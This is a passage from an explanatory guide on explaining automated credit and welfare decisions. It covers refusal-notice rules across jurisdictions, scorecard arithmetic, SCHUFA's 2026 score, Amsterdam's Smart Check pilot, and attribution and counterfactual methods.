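The lender must notify the applicant, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Regulation B expressly rules out saying only that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, which is close to the CJEU's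 requirement to explain the principles "actually applied".

But in the United States, the commentary lets a lender name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. Mara's letter could list "length of credit history" without stating that two years was too short or including a counterfactual, such as how long would have been enough. Lenders usually use reason codes for these letters, and different ways of calculating the codes can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

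A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender to disclose a credit score based on a credit agency's report if the score contributed to a refusal. The lender must also list the key factors that lowered the score, in order of importance. It can list up to four, plus the number of recent credit enquiries if that was also a key factor. It must also name the agency and explain how to get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it.

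The key factors behind a credit score can differ from the principal reasons for refusing credit, and lenders sometimes confuse the two. Suppose that an agency gives Mara a mediocre score because her credit history is short, and the bank refuses her because her income is too low for a €10,000 loan. The principal reason for the refusal is then her income, even though the key factor behind her score is her credit history. Under the commentary to Regulation B, listing the key factors does not satisfy the duty to explain the refusal.

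The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, applied them to AI in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023. It said that a lender cannot use the complexity of its algorithm to excuse vague reasons, or tick the nearest box on the official sample form if no box describes the real reason. Agencies can withdraw such guidance fairly easily, but the duty would remain because the statute and Regulation B themselves require specific and accurate reasons.

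### Job applicants and state rules

Rejected job applicants in the United States have no general right to be told why they were rejected. In a 2026 lawsuit, applicants are trying to get around this by using the Fair Credit Reporting Act against Eightfold, a company whose software scores candidates for employers. They argue that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports. That legal category covers far more than credit files, including reports on a person's character or personal characteristics that a reporting agency supplies for hiring decisions.

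If the court agrees, employers will need applicants' permission before they obtain such a report. Before rejecting an applicant because of it, they will also have to give her a copy and a summary of her rights, and she will be able to dispute errors. The outcome depends largely on whether Eightfold gathers and evaluates information about applicants for others, as a credit agency does, or only supplies software that employers use to sort their own applications. Even if the plaintiffs win on every point, an applicant might learn that she scored 2 out of 5 without learning why, because the duty to list key factors applies only to credit scores.

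California's approach is closer to Europe's. From January 2027, its privacy regulations require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring, to notify people beforehand. If a person asks, the business must also explain the logic that produced their result and how it used that result. The rules apply where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human review exempts a business only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, examines it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This test is much clearer than "draws strongly". The rules will not help many loan applicants, however, because California's privacy law exempts most of the personal data that banks handle under federal financial privacy rules.

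Colorado passed a broader AI act in 2024 that would have made organisations explain the principal reasons for adverse decisions in areas including lending, employment and education. Legislators then postponed its start from February to June 2026 to leave time for further changes, so an organisation in Colorado should check the current text. New York City's law on hiring tools centres instead on independent bias audits.

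### The United Kingdom after 2025

British law used to contain the same Article 22 as the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with more permissive rules, which took effect in February 2026. Most automated decisions no longer have to be necessary for a contract, based on explicit consent or authorised by a specific law. An organisation can usually rely on the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

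As safeguards, an organisation must give people information about significant automated decisions and let them put their case, contest the result and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and the organisation must consider how far profiling produced the result. A loan officer who confirms every recommendation in a few seconds would probably not count as meaningfully involved.

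Mara would also keep her right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The required level of detail is less certain than in the EU, because CJEU judgments made after 2020 do not bind British courts. But judges may consider them, and the British right uses the same words, so the Dun & Bradstreet judgment is a sensible guide for a bank writing its letters.

### The duties compared

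A bank operating in several of these places could write one letter that names the data, gives the main reasons and their approximate weight, explains the score's role in the decision and includes a counterfactual. It would still have to check local deadlines and required notices.

| Regime | Who explains | To whom | What | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Organisation responsible for the automated decision, including a credit agency whose score largely settles it | Scored person, on request | Data used, and procedure and principles actually applied | 2018; CJEU rulings in 2023 and 2025 |
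| Germany: section 37a | Whoever calculates the score | Scored person, on request | Data, main weights, what the score can tell its user, recipients | 20 November 2026 |
| Germany: section 30 | Lender | Consumer loan applicant, on request | Logic and risks of the automated check, and its effect on the decision | 20 November 2026 |
| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation using the high-risk system | Person adversely affected, on request | System's role and main elements of the decision | Probably 2 December 2027; arguably August 2026 |
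| US: Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender | Refused applicant, in the notice or on request | Specific principal reasons for the refusal | 1970s |
| US: Fair Credit Reporting Act | Lender using the credit score | Refused applicant, in the notice | Score and up to four key factors, plus enquiries where relevant | 2011 for scores in refusal notices |
| California: privacy regulations | Business whose technology replaces human decision-making | Person affected, on request, with a notice beforehand | Logic, result and how the business used it | January 2027 |
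| UK: 2025 act and data protection law | Organisation responsible for the automated decision | Scored person, with further detail on request | Information about the decision and its logic | February 2026 for the new safeguards |

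## Choosing a score whose arithmetic can be checked

Mara's refusal is much easier to explain if someone at the bank can calculate her score by hand. Suppose the bank replaces the model that estimated her risk of default at 12% with a scorecard. Lenders used scorecards long before machine learning became common, and the method is simple enough to follow from the old loan files to the decision.

### Building a scorecard

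The developers start with past loans and mark each one as good or bad, using the same test of three months' arrears as before. They choose four criteria and split each into bands, such as accounts between one and three years old. Every applicant in a band gets the same number of points.

The developers calculate the points from odds instead of percentages. If 25 borrowers repay for each one who defaults, the odds of repayment are 25 to 1. Logistic regression estimates how much each band changes the natural logarithm of these odds when the other criteria stay the same. The developers need the logarithm because it turns effects that multiply the odds into amounts that can be added, as the points on a scorecard must be.

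The bank then picks a scale. It wants 600 points to mean odds of 50 to 1, and every extra 20 points to double the odds. Those two choices fix the formula. Doubling the odds adds ln 2, or 0.693, to their logarithm, so one unit of the logarithm is worth 20 ÷ 0.693 = 28.85 points. The logarithm of 50 is 3.912, which accounts for 112.9 of the 600 points and leaves 487.1:

score = 487.1 + 28.85 × ln(odds)

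Suppose the old files show that borrowers with one missed payment had half the odds of otherwise similar borrowers with none. Half the odds means 20 points fewer, so the bank gives 200 points for a clean record and 180 for one missed payment. It fills in the other bands in the same way:

| Criterion | Points by band | Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history, past year | None missed 200; one missed 180; more 150 | 180 |
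| Age of oldest account | Under 1 year 95; 1 to 3 years 110; 3 to 10 years 130; older 150 | 110 |
| Enquiries by lenders, past year | None 105; one or two 90; more 70 | 90 |
| Existing loans | None 180; one 165; more 150 | 180 |
| **Total** | | **560** |

Mara's score of 560 is 40 points below 600, so her odds are 50 to 1 halved twice, or 12.5 to 1. One default for every 12.5 repayments is a risk of 1 ÷ 13.5, or 7.4%. The chief risk officer has set the new cut-off at 580, which means odds of 25 to 1 and a risk of 3.8%. Mara's risk is below the old limit of 10% but above the new one, so the bank still refuses her, even though her estimated risk is lower than it was under the old model.

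Only the differences between bands within each factor are meaningful. The bank could take 50 points from every band for existing loans and add them to every band for account age without changing anyone's total. Mara's 180 points for existing loans therefore don't show that loans mattered more than her account age. The bank can't work out which reasons to give her just by reading the biggest or smallest number in the last column.

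If the missed payment turns out to be another customer's, the loan officer can correct the score in seconds by changing 180 to 200, which raises Mara's total to 580. Houston's teachers could not get an individual score corrected this way.

But a scorecard can add up correctly and still be badly calibrated. If the bank expects 100 of every 1,350 borrowers who score 560 to default, and 200 do, it has underestimated the risk by half, even though every total on file is correct. Mara cannot detect this error by checking her own points.

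The bands also create some odd results. On the day Mara's oldest account turns three, she gains 20 points and her estimated odds double, although nothing else about her has changed. A missed payment subtracts 20 points whether the applicant has two years of history or twenty. The developers could add more bands, or a special rule for short histories, but each addition makes the card harder to use.

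### How an explainable boosting machine works

An explainable boosting machine keeps the addition but learns a curve for each input, so nobody has to choose the bands by hand. The risk might fall steeply over an account's first few years and then level off. The prediction is a sum:

ln(odds of default) = baseline + one value from each curve + a few values for pairs of inputs

The training algorithm cycles through the inputs one at a time. It fits a very small decision tree to account age alone and keeps only a fraction of the tree's correction. Then it does the same with enquiries, using the errors that remain, and so on for thousands of rounds. Finally, it adds up all the trees for account age. Since none of them used any other input, their sum is a single curve that the bank can print. The algorithm then looks for pairs of inputs that explain some of the remaining errors, and adds a grid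 of values for each of the most useful pairs.

For Mara, the sum might start from a baseline of −3.0, or a risk of 4.7%. Her missed payment adds 0.4, her short history 0.5 and her enquiries 0.1, while her steady salary subtracts 0.5. That makes −2.5, or a risk of 7.6%. A pair term for short history and steady salary subtracts another 0.2, because newcomers with regular pay have repaid better than the separate curves imply. A scorecard with four separate criteria can't include this adjustment. The final figure is −2.7, or a risk of 6.3%.

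These are the values the model uses, so the breakdown explains the calculation faithfully, though it may still be a poor guide to the world. When two inputs move together, such as account age and the applicant's age, the algorithm can divide their joint effect between them in several ways that predict about equally well, so reading one curve in isolation may mislead. An analyst with a free afternoon can read a model with fifteen curves and ten grids, but Mara can't.

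*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) contains the best-known example of why such curves are useful. A model of this type, trained on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, treated asthma as lowering the risk of death. Patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals had given them more intensive care, but using the score to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Doctors could find the asthma term and remove it. In a model that nobody could read, the same pattern might have gone unnoticed, because it made predictions on past patients more accurate.

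### The dispute over accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that complex and simple models often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful columns in a table, such as income or past arrests. Many developers assume instead that a readable model must predict worse. Rudin gave the example of a rule that predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, the rule was about as accurate as COMPAS.

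Rudin also argues on logical grounds that an explanation produced afterwards for a complex model cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, the organisation could use the explanation instead of the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong for some people, and a reviewer may not know which. She expects a readable alternative to exist in many cases, because if a dataset allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This second claim is an assumption about the data, and Rudin concedes that finding the simple model can take more skill and computing time.

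Critics reply that choosing a readable score may lead to worse decisions. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have long used treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and argued that careful testing should count for more than explanation. In lending, a better model can help applicants as well as the bank, because a lender that is better at telling good risks from bad can approve more people, possibly including Mara, at the same default rate.

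The older results mostly support Rudin's position. In the pneumonia study, the readable model with pair terms had an area under the curve of 0.858, against 0.846 for random forests, a standard method that averages many decision trees. The readable model and the best complex model both scored 0.783 at predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers who reported these results were promoting the readable model, which is a reason to look for independent results.

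In a broader test, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model, the family that includes explainable boosting machines, with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned all of them thoroughly, in 68,500 training runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

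Complex models have improved since Rudin wrote. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, tested it on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. In 2.8 seconds it beat a combination of the strongest older methods that had been tuned for four hours. On a scale where 1 is the best result on each dataset and 0 the worst, it averaged 0.952, against 0.822 for a well-tuned set of boosted trees. This scale can make small gaps look large. If every method on a dataset scores between 0.80 and 0.81 on the area under the curve, the worst still gets 0 and the best gets 1.

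A complex model can be worth using even if it is only slightly more accurate than the scorecard. Suppose the bank would have 4,000 defaults on 100,000 loans with the scorecard, but 3,800 on the same number of loans with the complex model. At a loss of €6,000 per default, the complex model saves the bank €1.2 million, and 200 fewer people end up in arrears. With only ten fewer defaults, the bank would save €60,000, which would hardly cover the extra work of explaining and auditing the complex model.

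To find out which of these situations it is in, the bank has to build a scorecard, an explainable boosting machine and a complex model from the same files, then compare them at the same approval rate on loans made after the training period. It can't get the answer from a benchmark. Rudin proposed a similar rule for high-stakes decisions, under which an organisation that wants to use a model nobody can read would have to report how well a readable one performs. That seems right, and it puts the work on the party that has the data. For tables of ordinary credit records, the bank should start with the readable model and use the complex one only if the comparison justifies it.

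### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA, the German credit agency that lost the European case on automated scores, switched to a readable score on 17 March 2026. The new scorecard has twelve criteria and replaces a method that used about 250 data points, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Huertas reports that SCHUFA presents the reform as voluntary, while other commentators think the court left it little choice.

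SCHUFA calls the result the first completely transparent credit score in the world. The points for the twelve criteria add up to a score between 100 and 999, and people see the same score as companies do. SCHUFA explains most of the criteria on separate pages, and Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, a German consumer guide, lists all twelve:

| Criterion | Range | How the points change |
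|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | 264 for none; 100 once settled, 135 after one year, 152 after two; no score while one is open |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | 117 for none, 82 for one, 44 for two, 0 for three or more |
| Enquiries outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | 99 for none or one, 71 for two, 40 for three, 0 for more |
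| Time at current address | 0–94 | 0 for the first seven months, 63 at ten years, 94 at 20 years |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 24 without a card; 0 for the first six months, 81 from 15 years |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 18 without one; 0 for the first three months, 69 from 20 years |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | 66 for none, 0 for three or more |
| Longest remaining term of instalment loans | 0–61 | 61 for no loan or up to three years, 0 for more than six |
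| Mortgage, or guarantee for one | 0–55 | 55 with, 0 without |
| Identity check | 0–38 | 38 if reported, 0 if not |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | 36 for none or over two years old, 0 for under one year |
| Status of instalment loans | 0–19 | 19 if repaid, 9 for none, 0 if open or badly ended |

Anyone can now check some of SCHUFA's statements about its own score. SCHUFA said enquiries have a weight of around 20%, down from 40% in its old score for banks. The two enquiry criteria are worth up to 216 of 999 points, or 22%, which is consistent with the 20% figure.

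Outsiders can also find results that SCHUFA might not have advertised. A student scores 737 if she has had a current account with an overdraft for four years, has no debts, no credit card and no recent enquiries, and moved last month. Expatica, a guide for foreigners in Germany, lists 709 to 775 as "good". If she then takes out her first credit card, she loses the 24 points she had for not having one, and SCHUFA deducts 35 more for the new contract. Her score falls to 678, which is only "acceptable", even though she has paid no bills late. Moving house can lower a score even more. A person with 780 points who leaves a flat after 20 years drops to 686, which moves them from the top class to the third.

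SCHUFA defends the address criterion with statistics that link a short stay at an address to payment difficulties. Nobody outside the company can use the published points to test that link or to judge whether 94 is the right maximum. The criterion may also become unlawful in November 2026, when new German rules bar address data from such scores. It is debatable whether the length of a stay counts as address data, but if it does, SCHUFA will have to rebuild part of its scorecard.

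Mara's 560 points stand for odds of 12.5 to 1, but a SCHUFA score of 737 points does not by itself convert into a risk. SCHUFA dropped percentages "for the sake of clarity". A customer can check every step up to the total and still not know how likely the agency thinks she is to default. SCHUFA says that the new score still predicts well and that its corporate customers have confirmed this in tests. Huertas reports the claim without a figure, so it does little to settle the dispute over simple models.

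When the new score started, SCHUFA said that about 25% of the companies that had used its older industry scores were using it, including eight of its 100 largest customers. It expected about 50% by the end of 2026, including 25 of the largest 100. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch, and the transition runs until the end of 2028. Until then, a customer may add up her twelve criteria correctly and still be refused because of an older score that she cannot reconstruct. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia raised this problem in Jäger's guide.

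According to SCHUFA figures cited by Huertas, 83% of people stayed in the same class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, so 8% could mean about five million. Some of them complained to consumer advice centres. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), published by the centres' national federation, vzbv, collects cases from March to May 2026. People reported that their ratings had fallen although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed, and that SCHUFA's replies explained the method in general without addressing their case. The federation chose these cases because they were striking, and it warns that they do not show how common such problems are.

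People failed to understand the new SCHUFA score even though its points are public, partly because many were asking why their rating had fallen. The published points alone can't explain a fall. SCHUFA would have to compare the new score with the old one criterion by criterion, and the old one had about 250 data points on a different scale. An organisation that replaces an opaque score should expect this question and prepare an answer, for instance by telling each person on which of the new criteria they lost the most points.

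Other complaints came from people who understood the criteria well enough but thought them unfair. One man had more than €300,000 in available funds, no debts and a score of 695. The twelve criteria don't include savings, so explaining his score would not have resolved his complaint. Another person asked what his flat had to do with his finances. vzbv treats such cases as evidence that the score is hard to follow, but some of them seem to show that people understood it, since they can only object to the points for a credit card's age if they know that those points exist.

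Younger people complained that short histories counted against them. According to Jäger's guide, SCHUFA responds that two thirds of those aged 18 to 25 are rated "good" or better. Both can be true. For example, the student with 737 points is in a good class, but she cannot reach the top one until time has passed, however carefully she behaves.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

From 2019, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a readable model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. It was an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

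Amsterdam wanted to run fewer investigations and find something in a higher share of them. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation. The journalists had obtained several versions of the model, so they could invent an applicant and see how each input changed the score.

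Listing the inputs also let laypeople argue about specific ones. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. The council then rejected the whole project as disproportionate, because by its figures only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Making the model readable did not resolve this objection to scoring applicants at all.

Before testing the model, the city defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of all applicants in each group. The original model failed this test. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of the same investigation.

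The same data could support the opposite complaint. When the model flagged a Dutch applicant, it was wrong 39.6% of the time, against 33.3% for a non-Dutch applicant. Both results are possible because investigators had labelled the two groups' cases as worth investigating at different rates. Lighthouse's percentages imply that the rate was about 60% for non-Dutch cases but only 47% for Dutch ones. This could reflect a real difference in the applications or the habits of earlier investigators, since the model learned which cases were worth investigating only from their judgements. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

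To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases they did the reverse. The gap between these groups almost vanished in tests, and the city went ahead with a pilot on live applications in 2023. The bias then turned up on the other side:

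| Stage | Wrongly flagged more often, by citizenship | Wrongly flagged more often, by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Roughly equal | Men, much as before |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The pilot covered fewer than 1,600 applications, so chance may account for some of it. Reweighting had also widened the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting bias on one characteristic might not correct it for combinations, such as being a woman with a migration background.

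The pilot failed on efficiency too. Smart Check increased the number of investigations, and a flagged application was hardly more likely to need one than before. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. A model trained on such data will score far too many applications as suspicious. The city could have fixed this problem by raising the cut-off, but that would not have removed the new bias.

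It is less clear how firmly the pilot shows that Smart Check was no better than caseworkers. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so it could only be compared with their earlier results. The Pulitzer Center article instead describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model. Privacy law also kept Lighthouse from seeing individual records, so it relied on the city to run its tests, and the city could not reproduce all of its own earlier results.

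The model's curves would not have shown any of the problems in the table. Nationality and gender were not inputs, so they had no curves. Any bias had to come through other inputs, such as the number of addresses, and the city found it by counting mistakes in each group after people had checked the cases. The curves could have helped the developers work out which inputs carried the bias, but not whether the investigators' old labels were right or what the model would do with next summer's applicants.

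In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. The city's entry in the national register, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use, but the September 2025 version still describes it as better than staff at choosing cases and fairer to almost all groups. Readers of the entry would learn which data the model used but get the wrong impression of how it performed.

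Screening went back to the caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often, according to the city's analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that this was also choosing a biased process. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

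## Giving the reasons behind one score

A scorecard lets the bank show Mara exactly how her points add up, but it doesn't determine which criterion was the main reason for her refusal. To identify that criterion, the bank has to compare her points with somebody else's, and the answer can depend on whose points it uses.

### Reason codes and baselines

Suppose the bank has refitted its scorecard on newer loans and kept the cut-off at 580. Mara's points are the same as before, but other bands have changed. One missed payment no longer lowers the score, and the top band for loans now goes to applicants who have already repaid a loan. The table compares her points with the maximum and with the average for all applicants.

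| Criterion | Mara | Maximum | Average | Mara against maximum | Mara against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 180 | 180 | 165 | 0 | +15 |
| Age of oldest account | 110 | 160 | 125 | −50 | −15 |
| Enquiries by lenders | 90 | 130 | 120 | −40 | −30 |
| Existing loans | 180 | 190 | 170 | −10 | +10 |
| **Total** | **560** | **660** | **580** | **−100** | **−20** |

The bank could truthfully give either account age or enquiries as the main reason for Mara's score, depending on its baseline, which is the set of points it subtracts hers from. She lost most on account age and then on enquiries if the baseline is the maximum, but the order reverses if it is the average.

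Measuring against the maximum shows how far Mara is from a perfect file. That may help her see where she can improve most over the years, but she needed only 20 more points to get the loan, not the 100 that would have made her file perfect. Measuring this way also favours criteria with a generous top band, so those criteria will appear in almost everyone's letter.

Comparing Mara's file with the average shows where hers is worse than a typical one. This suits the loan officer, who reads typical files all day and wants to know what is unusual about this one. Mara wants to know why the bank refused her and accepted somebody else, so the best comparison for her is with applicants who only just passed. On this card the average applicant scores exactly 580, so comparing her with the average works nearly as well, but it would not at a bank whose average applicant scores 640.

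*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports that lenders commonly set the baseline at or near the maximum, although a percentile such as the median is arguably more reasonable. The official commentary on the American rules for refusal letters, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable baselines: the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the average among all applicants. It doesn't mention the maximum, and it allows other methods only if they produce substantially similar results.

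For Mara, both baselines pick the same two main reasons, so a letter that lists only two would be similar under either. If the letter lists a third, the maximum baseline adds existing loans, on which she did better than average. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons and says only that more than four are unlikely to help, so a bank should not let its software always list four. Mara's fourth reason would be payment history, on which she lost no points.

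Reason codes also explain only the score. If Mara passes the scorecard and the loan officer then refuses her on his own judgement, the commentary requires the reasons to come from his review.

### Shapley values

Subtracting a baseline works on a scorecard because each criterion adds its points regardless of the others. In many models, the effect of one input depends on another, so explaining a score requires a rule for dividing their joint effect. Shapley values are one such rule. Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who had earned them together. For Mara's credit score, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between her score and a reference score.

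The calculation starts with the average applicant's file and replaces its entries with Mara's, one at a time. When the enquiries are replaced, the software notes how much the score changes. It does this for every possible order of replacement and averages the changes. For an input *i*, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*. There are n inputs, and |S| of them are in S. v(S) is the score of a mixed file, with Mara's values for the inputs in S and the average applicant's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

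The order makes no difference on the plain scorecard. Payment history always contributes +15, account age −15, enquiries −30 and existing loans +10. These add up to −20, which takes the average applicant's 580 down to Mara's 560.

Now suppose the bank adds a rule that takes off 24 more points when an applicant has both a young account and many enquiries. The rule applies to Mara but not to the average applicant. If account age is replaced before enquiries, it contributes −15, and the enquiries then trigger the rule and contribute −54. In the opposite order, enquiries contribute −30 and account age −39. Averaging over all orders gives each of them half of the 24 points:

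| Input | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history | +15 | +15 |
| Age of oldest account | −15 | −27 |
| Enquiries by lenders | −30 | −42 |
| Existing loans | +10 | +10 |
| **Mara's score** | **560** | **536** |

The equal split is a convention, and it's easy to misread. If Mara's enquiries improved to the average, she would gain 54 points, because she would recover the 30 points and also avoid the rule's full 24-point penalty. A letter that attributed a 42-point loss to her enquiries would report the Shapley value correctly but would understate how much she could gain by improving them.

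Four inputs give only 16 mixed files to score, but ten give 1,024 and thirty give more than a billion. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, therefore often estimates the values by sampling. It also usually replaces the single reference with a background sample of past customers and averages over them.

The choice of reference matters just as much here as on the scorecard. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit files with known true risks of default and trained a model made of many small decision trees. They explained each refusal by comparing the applicant with 50 others who had narrowly passed. When they picked the 50 most similar to the refused applicant instead of 50 at random, the leading reason changed for 32% of refusals. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed the leading reason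 for only about 7%.

In one case, chosen because the change was large, the applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her card limit. Compared with the random group, late payment was by far the largest reason for her score, and card use counted slightly in her favour. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late but used only 27% of their limits on average, so card use became the largest reason. Both explanations add up correctly, but comparing her with people who share her worst problem makes that problem look smaller. The random group therefore seems the better choice for a refusal letter.

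The same applicant's oldest account was over 24 years old, and its age was the second-largest reason for the refusal when she was compared with the random group. Sudjianto and Burakov had built the simulation so that a long history raised the risk for people who used much of their credit. "Length of credit history" would be a faithful reason for this score, and American rules would not require the letter to say more, but the applicant would almost certainly think her history was too short. A bank that wants people to understand the letter should say whether the history was too long or too short.

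### When inputs overlap

Credit files often contain several measures of nearly the same thing, and Shapley values divide their combined importance among them. Nair and colleagues trained a neural network on 50,000 simulated card customers and explained the refusal of an applicant with an 86% risk of default. Three measures of late payment received 31%, 17% and 29% of the difference from the reference, and the length of the credit history received 27%. Taken separately, even the largest late-payment measure looks barely more important than the length of the history. When the researchers treated the three measures as a single input, late payment accounted for 76%. A refusal letter that listed the inputs separately would also have used three of its reasons to describe one problem.

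Overlapping inputs also lead to impossible files. Suppose a model uses Mara's card balance, her card limit and the percentage of the limit she has used. If the software replaces only the balance, it may create a customer who owes €500 on a €5,000 limit but is recorded as having used 80% of it. No such customer was in the training data, so the model's output for this file is close to meaningless, but it still enters the average. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by replacing the three inputs together. This makes the reason vaguer, because a contribution from "card use" doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

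Another remedy is to fill in the missing entries only with values that are plausible given the others. This avoids many of the impossible files, but it can give a share to an input the model never uses, because that input is correlated with one it does use. A lender that has to name factors it actually scored can't rely on such an explanation.

Retraining can also change the reasons given for a score, because each training run may divide the effect of overlapping inputs differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs are correlated. It compared fifty models trained on the same data with different random seeds and found that the order of 23% of the pairs of inputs was unstable. The worst pair had a flip rate of 0.51, about what tossing a coin would give. The main reason given for Mara's score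 could therefore change after a routine model update even if nothing in her file had changed.

### Counterfactual explanations

*Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) points out that feature attributions explain Mara's score, whereas counterfactual explanations explain the bank's decision by showing what would have got her approved. Without a cut-off, there is no decision for a counterfactual to explain.

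To find one, the software searches for a file x′ that is as close as possible to Mara's file x but passes:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to score(x′) ≥ 580

On the scorecard without the extra rule, the loan officer can do the search by hand. Mara needs 20 more points to reach 580. With no enquiries in the past year, she would gain 40 and reach 600. If an account older than three years earns 135 points, having one would add 25 and bring her to 585. Having repaid a loan would add only 10, which isn't enough. For a complex model, the software might change the file in small steps and keep the changes that bring the score closer to 580 without moving the file far from the original.

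Mara already has two valid counterfactuals, and with a model that uses fifty inputs there may be thousands. Which one is "closest" depends on how the developers measure distance, including how many euros of debt they treat as equal to one month of account age. Different reasonable choices can lead to different advice. The search may also find a different counterfactual depending on where it starts. The bank can give Mara several options, but someone still has to choose which ones to show her.

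Some of the options will be impossible. Mara can't have opened her account a year earlier, and she can't delete a genuine enquiry today. The search can still suggest both, because it treats every number in her file as free to change. Developers can hold some inputs constant, let others only increase and keep the rest within limits. *FACE* (2019) went further and proposed looking for a path of changes that passes through files like those of real people.

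That is an improvement, but a common kind of file may still be out of reach for a particular person. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) makes this objection to methods that judge feasibility by closeness to past data. Many people may earn €6,000 a month, but that is little evidence that Mara can. Time also changes several inputs together. If she waits a year and makes no new applications, her enquiries will drop out and her account will pass three years, which would bring her score to 625. A search for the smallest change would never propose this, although it's probably the most useful advice the bank could give her.

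The bank may also refuse Mara again after she follows the advice. Nair and colleagues point out that the line between approval and refusal is an estimate. A counterfactual that puts her at exactly 580 may fail after the next refit, so the bank should allow a margin and tell her that the advice applies to the current model.

Counterfactuals that an applicant can't act on are still useful to an auditor. If changing only an applicant's sex turns a refusal into an approval, the auditor has direct evidence that the model uses sex. Developers should therefore limit the search to changes an applicant could make when the results go into letters to applicants, but not when they are testing the model.

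### Explanations that disagree

Developers often have several explanation methods installed and can run them all on the same score. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews in which 21 of 25 data scientists said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled an explanation in which a bankruptcy had counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it had counted against refusal.

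Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on several models, using data that included COMPAS scores and German loan applications. One was a version of SHAP, and another was LIME, which makes many small changes to a case and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs. The other four measure how sensitive the output is to each input. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which had only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants.

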